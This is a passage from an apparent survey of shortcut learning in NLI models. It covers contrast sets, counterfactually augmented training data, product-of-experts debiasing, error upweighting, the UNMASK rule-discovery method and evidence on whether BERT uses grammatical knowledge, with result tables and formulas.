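| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Does an argument support a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Is a sentence true of two photos? (NLVR2) | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? (English parsing) | Parser using ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

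The edited examples are not much harder for people. On film reviews, researchers who hadn't written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. Across the four tasks with human scores, the largest drop was 6.8 points.

Consistency is lower than accuracy partly because of arithmetic. If each set has one original and one edit, with accuracies a and b, and the model gets both wrong in a share w of the sets, then

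$$\text{consistency} = a + b - 100\% + w.$$

For the parser, this gives a w of about 7%, so it got exactly one sentence right in about 76% of the sets. One set contains "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". The "with" phrase belongs to "talks" in the first sentence and to "demanded" in the second. A parser that attaches the phrase to the same word both times gets exactly one sentence right. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser mostly did this, basing its choice on the words before the phrase and ignoring the phrase's content.

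However, consistency isn't comparable across tasks. The BoolQ sets contain almost five edits on average, so a model must get about six answers right to pass one. Also, contrast sets can prove only that a model fails, because nobody can write every possible edit of an example.

### Training on edited pairs

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) collected edited versions of 2,500 sampled SNLI pairs for training. Online workers edited each pair to make each of the other two labels correct, once by changing only the hypothesis and once by changing only the premise. For example, the premise "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise" originally came with the contradictory hypothesis "The man has no glasses". The hypothesis was edited to "The man wears glasses" for entailment and "The man wears bifocals"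 for neutral.

Three other workers checked each edit, and the team discarded about 9% of the data. The final training set had about 1,670 originals and 6,660 edits. BERT's accuracy after training on different data was:

| Training data | Ordinary SNLI test | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
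| 8,300 pairs: originals and edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The edited premises expose annotation artefacts in the hypotheses. Each hypothesis in the edited-premise test appears with the two labels it did not originally have, so a model that guesses the original label from the hypothesis will do worse than chance. A hypothesis-only network trained on 500,000 pairs scored 69.0% on the ordinary test and 15.4% on the edited-premise test.

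Training BERT on the edited pairs instead of the same number of ordinary pairs raised its accuracy by 20 points on edited premises and 3.5 points on edited hypotheses, but lowered it by about 4 points on ordinary pairs. The test edits came from the same collection process as the training edits, so the gains don't show that BERT became better at inference on other data.

Kaushik and colleagues did test on other kinds of text for a second task, judging whether a review is positive. They trained BERT on 3,400 film reviews, either all ordinary or half of them edited. Including the edited reviews raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

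### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a theory of what edits should achieve. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should give any information about the label. SNLI has three balanced labels, so each label should be correct for a third of the examples containing any given word. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

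This standard is strict because "amazing" usually signals praise in real film reviews, and a classifier that uses it will be more accurate. Gardner and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a classifier has learned which words reviewers tend to choose rather than how sentences express opinions. A review can use "amazing" sarcastically or after a negation.

To find words that break the rule, they use a standard statistical test. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences have a particular label, then

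$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where p₀ is the share expected by chance, 1/3 for SNLI. The same formula works for two-word phrases. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* lists 340 occurrences of "nobody has" in SNLI, all in contradictions, and 33,127 of "in the", 42% of them in contradictions. The z-values for contradiction are

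$$\frac{1.00-0.333}{\sqrt{0.222/340}} \approx 26 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.42-0.333}{\sqrt{0.222/33127}} \approx 33.$$

Both are far above the cutoff, which is about 5 after correcting for the 28,000 words in SNLI. The evidence for a link is stronger for "in the", although "nobody has" predicts the label much better.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove such links. Suppose a task has two labels, and people discard 10% of the examples in which a word appears with the label they don't expect. The other label then accounts for 1/(2 − 0.1), or 52.6%, of the word's occurrences, however many examples they collect. z is about 0.5 with 100 occurrences and 5.3 with 10,000.

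Models seem to learn these links. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, after training it on SNLI. For each label, the 50 words with the highest z-values raised the label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than the 50 with the lowest. One-word inputs are unnatural, though, and the high-z groups may include words that strongly predict the label as well as common words that predict it only weakly.

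The theory also predicts that edited examples will have no links between words and labels if about half of the edits involving each word change the label. This prediction relies on strong assumptions of independence, which human editors can't fully meet. In the BoolQ contrast sets, 43% of the edits involving the median word changed the label, and almost no word in the edited questions had a significant link to the answer. In the IMDb contrast sets, every edit changed the label, and the links looked much the same as before.

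That prediction applies only to the edited examples, but counterfactually augmented data also includes the originals. If every edit reverses one of two labels, a word that editors leave unchanged appears equally often with both labels in the combined data, so it is no longer correlated with the label. The words that editors add or remove can still predict the label, and a model may learn to rely on them.

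### No better than ordinary pairs

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether training on the NLI edits by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton helps on outside data, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained the smaller RoBERTa on a combined 8,300 originals and edits, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on the 1,700 originals alone, with 20 runs per training set. On MNLI, the models trained with the edits did better than those trained on the originals alone, but no better than those trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

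Adding the edits to the 1,700 original training examples made the model do worse on one of the stress tests by Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. They report no detailed results for HANS because accuracy was consistently below 3%, presumably on the non-entailed pairs.

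Training on edited pairs may have failed to help partly because the pairs are repetitive. Four edits of one pair share most of their words, and the training set with edits had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Editing a pair also seems to take workers about as long as writing a new one. Huang and colleagues therefore see no obvious value in paying for such edits as training data.

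### Which differences do the edits cover?

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the result to what the edits leave unchanged. For example, if the premise describes two children eating pizza, an editor might change "The two children near the lady are eating something" to "The two children near the lady are drinking something". Only the verb differs, so only the verb predicts the label in this pair. The word "two" appears in both sentences, so a model trained on many such edits may learn to ignore numbers. It would then miss the contradiction if "two" became "three".

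A simple linear model shows why. Let v be the value of a feature that the edit doesn't change, and let the label be y = 1 for the original and y = −1 for the edit. The average of v times y over the two examples is

$$\frac{v\cdot 1 + v\cdot(-1)}{2} = 0.$$

A feature that editors leave unchanged has no correlation with the label in the combined data, whether it is a shortcut or a valid clue. Edits therefore stop unchanged shortcuts from predicting the label, but they also hide any valid clue that editors never change. Joshi and He prove that, in a theoretical model of this setup, edits that cover too few of the valid clues can lead to larger errors than training without edits.

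To test this with RoBERTa, they sorted the SNLI edits by type. Each training set had 1,400 examples, either 700 originals with one edit each or 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show percent accuracy on different types of edit.

| Training data | One or a few words replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
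| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about 4 points, but lowered it by 14 points on negation and 7 on replaced words. Training on replaced words produced a similar pattern, although the standard deviation between runs reached 5 points for some scores. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, transferred better but didn't beat training on ordinary pairs when tested on replaced phrases.

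Joshi and He fixed the total at 1,400 examples and found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they added more types of edit. With all types included, accuracy was higher than with ordinary pairs, but this advantage held only for training sets below about 2,000 examples. Each new ordinary pair can bring a new kind of difference, whereas workers seem to keep making the same kinds of edit.

The benefit also depends on pretraining. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI when trained on the full set of edits and 59.7% when trained on ordinary pairs, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. Joshi and He suggest that RoBERTa already learns more than BERT from the rare but useful examples in ordinary data, which is consistent with Tu and colleagues' results on counterexamples.

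The edits also strengthened two known shortcuts. In the edited data, hypotheses with a negation were even more often contradictions than in the original pairs, and pairs with high word overlap were even more often entailments. Deletion may again explain the second pattern, since it is an easy way to make a hypothesis true. On MNLI pairs with a negation in the hypothesis but a label other than contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training with edits and 63.3% after training with ordinary pairs. The effect of the stronger word-overlap pattern on the model is unclear, because accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS was below 10% after both kinds of training.

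### Can a different training method help?

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, kept the NLI edits by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton but changed how models learn from them. They put each original and its edits in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before updating its weights. They also added a contrastive loss to the usual classification loss:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{contrastive}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{classification}}.$$

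The contrastive loss makes a model's vectors more similar for examples with the same label and less similar for examples with different labels. An original and its edit differ in only a few words, but other examples in the batch differ in many. Learning to separate all the examples with different labels should therefore push the model to use more than the edited words.

The table compares this method with ordinary training. The negation test is the stress test described above, and the last column averages the scores on both MNLI sets and three stress tests. Each method used the same amount of training data, and all scores are averages over seven runs.

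| Model and training | MNLI, matched | Negation | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary pairs | 57.4 | 41.0 | 52.4 |
| BERT, edits, usual loss | 58.5 | 35.4 | 52.7 |
| BERT, edits, PairCFR | 60.5 | 39.2 | 55.6 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary pairs | 70.4 | 52.5 | 64.7 |
| RoBERTa, edits, usual loss | 70.4 | 45.8 | 63.8 |
| RoBERTa, edits, PairCFR | 71.8 | 55.2 | 66.8 |

With the usual loss, training on pairs brought little or no gain on MNLI and worse results on negation, as Huang and colleagues also found. PairCFR beat ordinary training on pairs by about 2 to 3 points on average. The edits don't explain all of this improvement, because a contrastive method that used back translations instead raised RoBERTa's average to 65.9%, a gain more than half as large as PairCFR's. The same method did not improve BERT's average, so the edits seem to matter more for BERT.

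Qiu and colleagues also found that T5 averaged 64.5% when trained with four edits per original, compared with 58.6% with one. They credit the greater variety for the gain, but the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples. The four-edit model also beat a T5 model trained on 20,000 ordinary pairs, which averaged 61.2%. Most of that lead came from the word-overlap stress test (67.1% against 52.9%). On MNLI itself, the lead was 1.5 points on the matched set and 0.2 on the mismatched one.

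Another response is to allow larger edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to change film reviews more extensively and naturally. Training on the edited reviews improved sentiment classification both in and out of distribution, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits. This fits the argument about variety, but the evidence is for sentiment, where minimal edits had already worked better than for NLI.

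### Edits and pairs written by language models

Language models can now produce edits cheaply, which weakens the objection about cost. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* used GPT-5 mini to edit the premises of SNLI examples that contained two-word phrases strongly predictive of a label, such as "nobody is". The hypotheses stayed fixed. Only edits that both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved went into the data.

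This produced 14,631 edits for training. A small ELECTRA model, already trained on SNLI, was trained further on the edits, their originals and an equal number of ordinary pairs. Each of the three training passes used a new random sample of ordinary pairs. A second version was trained on only the edits and their originals.

| ELECTRA | Ordinary SNLI pairs | Contrast pairs, accuracy | Contrast pairs, consistency |
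|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Edits and originals only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Mixed with ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary pairs prevented most of the forgetting. The 17.5-point gain in consistency mostly follows arithmetically from the 8.7-point gain in accuracy. ELECTRA almost never got both examples of a pair wrong, before or after the extra training, so each point of accuracy adds about two points of consistency.

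The test also closely resembles the training data. Its 468 edits came from the same pipeline and targeted many of the same phrases, and the study tested no other dataset. The study has no comparison with extra training on ordinary pairs alone, so it doesn't address the objection by Huang and colleagues.

Some labels may also follow a different rule from SNLI's, because the judges had to assume that anything the premise doesn't mention is absent from the scene. Under that rule, the neutral example in SNLI's instructions, about puppies running to catch a stick, would be a contradiction because its premise mentions no stick.

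Models can also write whole pairs, but these pairs may contain the same shortcuts as the data the models learned from. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested this in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They fine-tuned one copy on MNLI to write new pairs and another to classify pairs. They trained the classifier first on between none and nearly all of MNLI, then on up to 73,080 more pairs, either real or synthetic.

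The synthetic pairs contained more word overlap. In 3.9% of the synthetic entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise, compared with 1.6% of the real ones. But such full overlap also became more common in pairs with other labels. The share of full-overlap pairs labelled "entailment" rose only from 89.9% to 91.7%, so predicting entailment from full overlap was hardly more reliable than before.

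Accuracy on HANS did not consistently fall. Zhang and Pavlick had predicted better accuracy on MNLI and worse accuracy on HANS, but this happened only when the classifier had started with 20,000 MNLI pairs. Still, in most settings, extra real pairs raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than extra synthetic pairs did.

A deliberately biased selection of synthetic pairs, in which every entailed pair had full overlap and no other pair did, had a much larger effect. Training on it drove accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS towards zero. Synthetic data can therefore strengthen the shortcut, but this generator's unfiltered output was not biased enough to do so reliably. The experiment covers only one small model and one round of generation, so it can't show whether the bias would build up if each new model were trained on the previous one's output.

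## Can training discourage shortcuts without new data?

Changing how a model learns from its existing data can weaken a shortcut, though usually less than adding counterexamples does. The methods in this section give more influence to the few counterexamples already in the training set. Most raised the smaller BERT's HANS accuracy by 5 to 17 points and lowered its MNLI accuracy by up to 4 points.

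### Multiplying two models

The best-known method is the product of experts. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, applied it to shortcuts at about the same time. They first train a shortcut model, which sees only the suspected shortcut, such as the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. They then freeze it and train the main model, such as BERT, on the product of the two models' probabilities. If b(y) is the shortcut model's probability for label y and p(y) is the main model's, the combined probability is

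$$\hat p(y) = \frac{b(y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k b(k)\,p(k)}.$$

After training, they discard the shortcut model and use the main model alone.

Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Split the information in a sentence pair into the shortcut s and everything else, r, and assume that s and r are independent once the label is known. Then

$$P(y \mid s, r) \;\propto\; P(y \mid r)\,P(s \mid y) \;\propto\; P(y \mid r)\,\frac{P(y \mid s)}{P(y)}.$$

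MNLI's labels are about equally common, so P(y) is roughly constant and can be ignored. If the shortcut model supplies P(y | s), the label's probability given the shortcut, the main model can best fit the data by learning P(y | r), the label's probability given everything else.

Suppose there are only two labels. The shortcut model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.95 because the sentences share all their words, and the main model is still undecided at 0.5. The combined probability of entailment is then 0.95. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's combined probability. The "pull", which is how strongly the pair pushes the main model's score towards the correct label, equals 1 minus that probability.

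| | Entailed pair | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, main model alone | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Loss, product | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Pull, main model alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pull, product | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If the shortcut is right for 95 of every 100 such pairs, the 95 entailed pairs push the main model towards entailment with a total strength of 95 × 0.05 = 4.75, and the 5 counterexamples push it away with a total strength of 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. These cancel, so the main model gains nothing by learning the shortcut. Without the shortcut model, the totals would be 47.5 towards entailment and 2.5 away from it.

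The balance depends on the shortcut model's confidence matching its accuracy. If its confidence were 0.99 instead of 0.95, the totals would be 0.95 and 4.95, and the main model would start to learn the opposite shortcut.

The method also needs some counterexamples in the training data. He and colleagues put the name of a label in front of every SNLI hypothesis. When this marker matched the correct label in 90% of the training examples but was random in the test, ordinary models lost about 20 points, while models trained with the product lost at most about 5. When the marker was right in every training example, all the models scored at chance on the test.

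### Results with a known shortcut

For HANS, Clark and colleagues built a simple shortcut model that uses word overlap, word similarity, and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. Training with the product raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9% but lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.2% to 83.0%.

Reweighting, a simpler method, multiplies each example's loss by 1 − b(y), where y is the correct label, so the counterexample above would get a weight of 0.95 and the entailed pair 0.05. It did slightly better, reaching 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MNLI. But Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs, so the 1.3-point lead on HANS may be due to chance.

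Reweighting can fail where the product works. In another of their experiments, a marker in front of each MNLI hypothesis almost always indicated a wrong label, which left two possible answers. The shortcut model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% for nearly every example, so the weights were nearly equal. On a test set with random markers, reweighting scored 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 77.3% for the product.

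Results from He et al. suggest that pretraining matters here too. Training with a shortcut model based on hand-built features such as overlap raised BERT's HANS accuracy from about 52% to 69%, but ESIM's only from about 50% to 54%. These accuracies are calculated from the reported F1 scores for both labels. BERT also lost 3 points on MNLI, while ESIM lost 9. This fits the view that pretrained models learn more from a few counterexamples.

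The gain may not have come from targeting word overlap. When the shortcut model was given only the hypothesis, and so could not measure overlap, BERT still reached about 67% on HANS and lost only 0.2 points on MNLI. Longer training may explain part of both gains. He and colleagues trained BERT for eight epochs with the product but four without it, and Tu and colleagues found that BERT kept improving on HANS after its MNLI accuracy had levelled off.

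Deleting the examples that the shortcut model gets right is too drastic. When the shortcut model used the hand-built features, deletion lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy to 51.7% and made BERT label nearly all HANS pairs as non-entailment, including the entailed ones.

### Methods that need no named shortcut

A developer who doesn't know which shortcuts a dataset contains can use a model with little training or little capacity as the shortcut model, because models tend to learn shortcuts early.

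Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, trained a copy of BERT on only 2,000 MNLI examples. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used all of MNLI but a much smaller BERT, with 4 million parameters instead of 110 million. They then examined 1,000 training pairs that the small model got wrong with high confidence. Most of these errors fit one of two shortcuts that they had not specified in advance. In 43%, the model had predicted "contradiction" for a hypothesis with a negation, and in another 43%, it had predicted "entailment" for a pair that shared at least five words.

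The table compares these methods with those that use known overlap features. The main model is always the smaller BERT.

| Method | Shortcut model | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, Clark and colleagues | Overlap features | 62.4 → 69.2 | 84.2 → 83.5 |
| Product, Clark and colleagues | Overlap features | 62.4 → 67.9 | 84.2 → 83.0 |
| Product, Utama and colleagues | BERT trained on 2,000 pairs | 61.5 → 68.5 | 84.5 → 80.7 |
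| Product, Sanh and colleagues | Very small BERT | 62.4 → 68.8 | 84.5 → 81.4 |
| Product plus ordinary loss, Sanh and colleagues | Very small BERT | 62.4 → 67.9 | 84.5 → 83.3 |

The general methods do about as well on HANS as the targeted ones, but the plain product of experts lowers MNLI accuracy more. One reason is that a weak general model also classifies many pairs correctly without using shortcuts, and the main model then learns less from those pairs. Adding the ordinary loss back in recovers most of the lost accuracy.

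Sanh and colleagues also report accuracy separately for the two halves of HANS. With the plain product, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, but accuracy on the entailed pairs fell from 98.1% to 81.1%, which offset more than half of the gain. On the hard part of MNLI, where a hypothesis-only classifier fails, the product made almost no difference (77.0% before, 76.5% after).

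The main model performs badly if the shortcut model is too good. When Sanh and colleagues used a BERT with 41 million parameters as the shortcut model, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but only 3% of the entailed ones and 28% of MNLI, which is below chance. It had apparently learned to avoid whatever answer the shortcut model would give.

Utama and colleagues also applied the product to paraphrases, using a BERT trained on 500 QQP examples as the shortcut model. Judging by their F1 scores, accuracy rose from about 37% to 60% on PAWS but fell from about 91% to 84% on QQP. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would still do better on PAWS, at roughly 70%. The model did learn something, since its F1 score on the PAWS paraphrases was 44, compared with about 30 for a model that gave the same mix of answers at random.

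### Upweighting training errors

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and then train a second model on data that repeats those examples several times.

"Just Train Twice" sorted MNLI pairs into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation. An ordinary model did worst on neutral pairs with a negation, at 67.9% accuracy. Training twice raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6% but lowered average accuracy from 82.4% to 78.6%. A method that uses the group of every training example reached 77.7% on the worst group and lowered average accuracy by only 1 point.

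Errors are a crude way to find counterexamples. The worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the errors, and the errors included 67.1% of the group. The share of the training data that the method repeated was therefore

$$\frac{0.671 \times 1.0\%}{2.2\%} \approx 30\%.$$

Most of those pairs must have been difficult for other reasons, or mislabelled.

Stacey and colleagues tried a similar idea on GPT-4o-mini, a closed model. Developers can fine-tune it through OpenAI's interface but can't change its loss, which rules out the product of experts. The researchers replaced up to 500 training examples per label with ones that the model had misclassified. Average accuracy barely changed on six difficult test sets, including the three ANLI rounds (59.6% before, 59.4% after), and fell by a percentage point on five easier ones.

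### UNMASK: finding the shortcuts automatically

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, tries to name the shortcuts first and then train against them. It works in four stages:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 MNLI pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. Each comes with a line of code that checks for it, for example whether the two sentences share more than two words. GPT-4o proposed 625 rules, of which 172 remained after a program had removed faulty rules and duplicates.
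2. A statistical test looks for a link between each rule and a label in 70% of the data, then repeats the test on the other 30%. The ten best rules that pass both times go forward.
3. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern but keep the label, as described earlier for word overlap. The rule's own code confirms that the pattern is gone. A classifier counts as using the rule if its probability for the linked label falls significantly, by more than 3 points on average.
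4. The rules that a classifier uses become the input of a shortcut model for the product of experts. Training also gives more weight to pairs with a rare combination of pattern and label.

BERT used nine of the ten rules and RoBERTa used six. The rule about sharing more than two words had the largest effect. Removing that pattern lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points, but edits often removed several patterns at once, so this is an upper limit on the effect of that rule alone.

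Ravuru and Srivastava say that UNMASK independently rediscovers the known overlap and negation shortcuts. The overlap result is less impressive because GPT-4o's prompt mentions word overlap as an example of what a rule may compute. GPT-4o's training data probably also includes papers about MNLI's artefacts.

The tenth rule applies when the premise contains a word like "always" and the hypothesis contains a word like "never". They also present it as evidence that models can ignore a pattern that strongly predicts a label. But removing the pattern lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing negations did (7.9 points). The test for this rule had only 27 usable pairs, too few to detect such an effect reliably.

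The table gives HANS accuracy with the standard deviation over three runs. Both versions of the product use UNMASK's rules.

| Training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 74.5 ± 1.4 |
| Upweighting training errors | 58.2 ± 2.1 | 72.5 ± 0.3 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 ± 4.1 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |
| Product with extra weights | 65.0 ± 4.4 | 78.6 ± 0.6 |

The extra weights in the last row add about one point for BERT, far less than the spread between runs, so the product accounts for nearly all of the improvement. BERT's 12.6-point gain is also partly due to its low starting score. In 2019, Clark and colleagues used hand-built overlap features to raise BERT's score from 62.4% to 67.9%.

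The value of the automatic search is also uncertain. A product built on the ten single words most closely linked to labels reached 60.5% on HANS, but Ravuru and Srivastava ran it only once. Its accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs was 40%, which is within the range of 37% to 75% over three runs with UNMASK's rules.

On the counterexamples, BERT's accuracy with the full method rose from 10% to 55% for lexical overlap, from 5% to 35% for constituents and from 1% to 19% for subsequences. The gains were larger where MNLI had more matching counterexamples, as expected, since the method can only amplify what the data already contains. McCoy and colleagues counted 261 counterexamples in MNLI, of which 189 fit only the lexical overlap heuristic, 58 also fit the constituent heuristic, and 14 fit the subsequence heuristic but not the constituent one. The published scores imply that accuracy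 on entailed pairs fell from about 99% to 93%, although the paper reports that it stayed above 97%.

The gains did not extend to other inference sets. With the product, BERT's accuracy on SNLI was unchanged at about 80%, and it scored between 23% and 30% on the three ANLI rounds, below chance.

### Tuning on the test and creating new shortcuts

Some published gains depend on choices that require access to the challenge set. Clark and colleagues also tested a version of the product in which the main model learns how much weight to give the shortcut model's predictions, with a penalty to keep that weight from falling to zero. They tuned the strength of this penalty on the test sets, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. On HANS, the tuned version still did worse than plain reweighting (66.2% against 69.2%). On a set of questions about images, it had the best score, 52.1%, compared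 with 48.7% without the penalty, but some of that lead may come from the tuning.

Liu and colleagues' method trains without group labels but needs them on a validation set to choose settings such as how long to train the first model. In classifying bird photos, its accuracy on the worst group was 86.7% with settings chosen for that group and 62.5% with settings chosen for average accuracy. The method therefore still requires someone to know the shortcut in advance. Utama and colleagues avoided this by choosing their settings from the training data alone. They looked for a shortcut model that was right on 60% to 70% of the training examples it had not seen and highly confident in more than 90% of its predictions.

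Training against one shortcut can also make a model rely more on others, a finding that Stacey and colleagues cite from Ravichander and colleagues (2023). Utama and colleagues' results on four other inference sets are consistent with this. They used a third method, which trains BERT to be less confident on pairs that a shortcut model gets right. They compared a shortcut model for word overlap with their general one. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with ordinary training.

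| Test set | Word overlap only | General shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| SICK | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| SciTail | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| RTE | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | −0.6 | +0.4 |

The targeted model lowered accuracy on two of the four sets, and the general model on none. But the drops were about half a point, and the paper doesn't report how much they varied between runs, so they are only weak evidence that a new shortcut had formed.

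## Do models lack the knowledge of grammar or fail to use it?

After pretraining, BERT seems to have much of the grammar it needs for simple active sentences, but fine-tuning on MNLI often doesn't teach the model to use it. For passives and some other constructions, the knowledge may be missing or very hard to extract.

Two results about BERT seem to conflict. Goldberg (2019) found that it handles subject-verb agreement well. In "The doctors near the lawyer are tired", the verb has to match "doctors" rather than the closer noun "lawyer", so a model that reliably predicts "are" must have some way of finding the subject. Yet when McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, it scored 0% on pairs like "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Finding the subject of each sentence would have been enough to determine that the first does not entail the second.

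Either the pretrained model doesn't represent who did what to whom, or it does and the fine-tuned model doesn't use it. The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | Knowledge is missing | Knowledge is present but unused |
|---|---|---|
| Try to read the roles from the pretrained vectors | Fails | Succeeds |
| Add a few counterexamples to the training data | Little gain, or a gain only on the same templates | A large gain that carries over to other constructions |
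| Test the model before fine-tuning | Fails | May do better than after fine-tuning |
| Repeat fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights | Every run fails | Some runs may succeed |

The large gains that Min and colleagues got from a few hundred inverted sentences fit the last column.

### Reading the roles from BERT's vectors

Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, on a model's vectors to see whether it can recover some property of the text. Lovering and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes recovered semantic roles, such as who is following and who is being followed, from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy. A model needs this information to tell "the lawyer followed the judge" from "the judge followed the lawyer".

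This is good evidence against a complete lack of knowledge, but it has two gaps. First, the noun before the verb in ordinary English usually names whoever is doing the action, so a probe could score well from word order alone and still fail on passives. Second, inference requires comparing the roles in two sentences, and a model could represent the roles in each without representing whether they match. Lee and colleagues argue that accuracy alone often can't show what a model understands, and they rate probing as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable or predictive.

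### Learning a feature and learning to prefer it

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested separately whether a model can learn a grammatical feature and whether it prefers that feature to a superficial one. They pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the smaller of the original RoBERTa models, which they estimate was pretrained on 30 billion words.

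Each model then learned to sort sentences into two classes, using training data that fitted two rules equally well. In one task, class 1 contained sentences like "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase", and class 0 contained sentences like "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase". Either a grammatical rule (the main verb ends in "-ing") or a superficial one (the sentence contains the word "the") separates these classes. Each test sentence satisfied only one of the two rules, so a model's answers showed which rule it had learned. Pairing four grammatical features with five superficial ones gave 20 tasks.

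The score was the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and those given by the grammatical rule. It is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical rule and −1 if it always follows the superficial feature. If the two classes are equally common and the model has the same error rate on both, the score equals 2A − 1, where A is accuracy under the grammatical rule.

In control tasks, where only one feature predicted the class, most models scored near the maximum, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned two grammatical features poorly. Results on the ambiguous tasks were very different. Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples to the superficial rule.

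| Pretraining text | Preference without counterexamples | Share of counterexamples at which grammar took over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | Superficial | Not fully even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million words | Superficial | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Superficial | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words (original RoBERTa) | Mixed, often grammatical | Change already under way at 0% |

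Most of these models could therefore learn the grammatical features but didn't prefer them, which strongly supports the view that models have grammatical knowledge they don't use. The result also suggests how pretraining helps. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models need far more text to acquire a preference for grammatical features than to learn the features themselves.

The numbers roughly fit what Tu and colleagues found on HANS. Strict counterexamples to word overlap make up about 0.2% of MNLI, which is in the range where the amount of pretraining determined what these models learned. BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words, more than the 1-billion-word models and less than the original RoBERTa. But the tasks are much simpler than NLI, so the match may be a coincidence.

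The last row of the table also needs some caution. The original RoBERTa learned from news and other web text as well as from books and Wikipedia, so its training data differed in type as well as amount. The models' preference also depended on the superficial feature. Even without counterexamples, most models ignored sentence length, but they strongly preferred to use whether a sentence was in title case.

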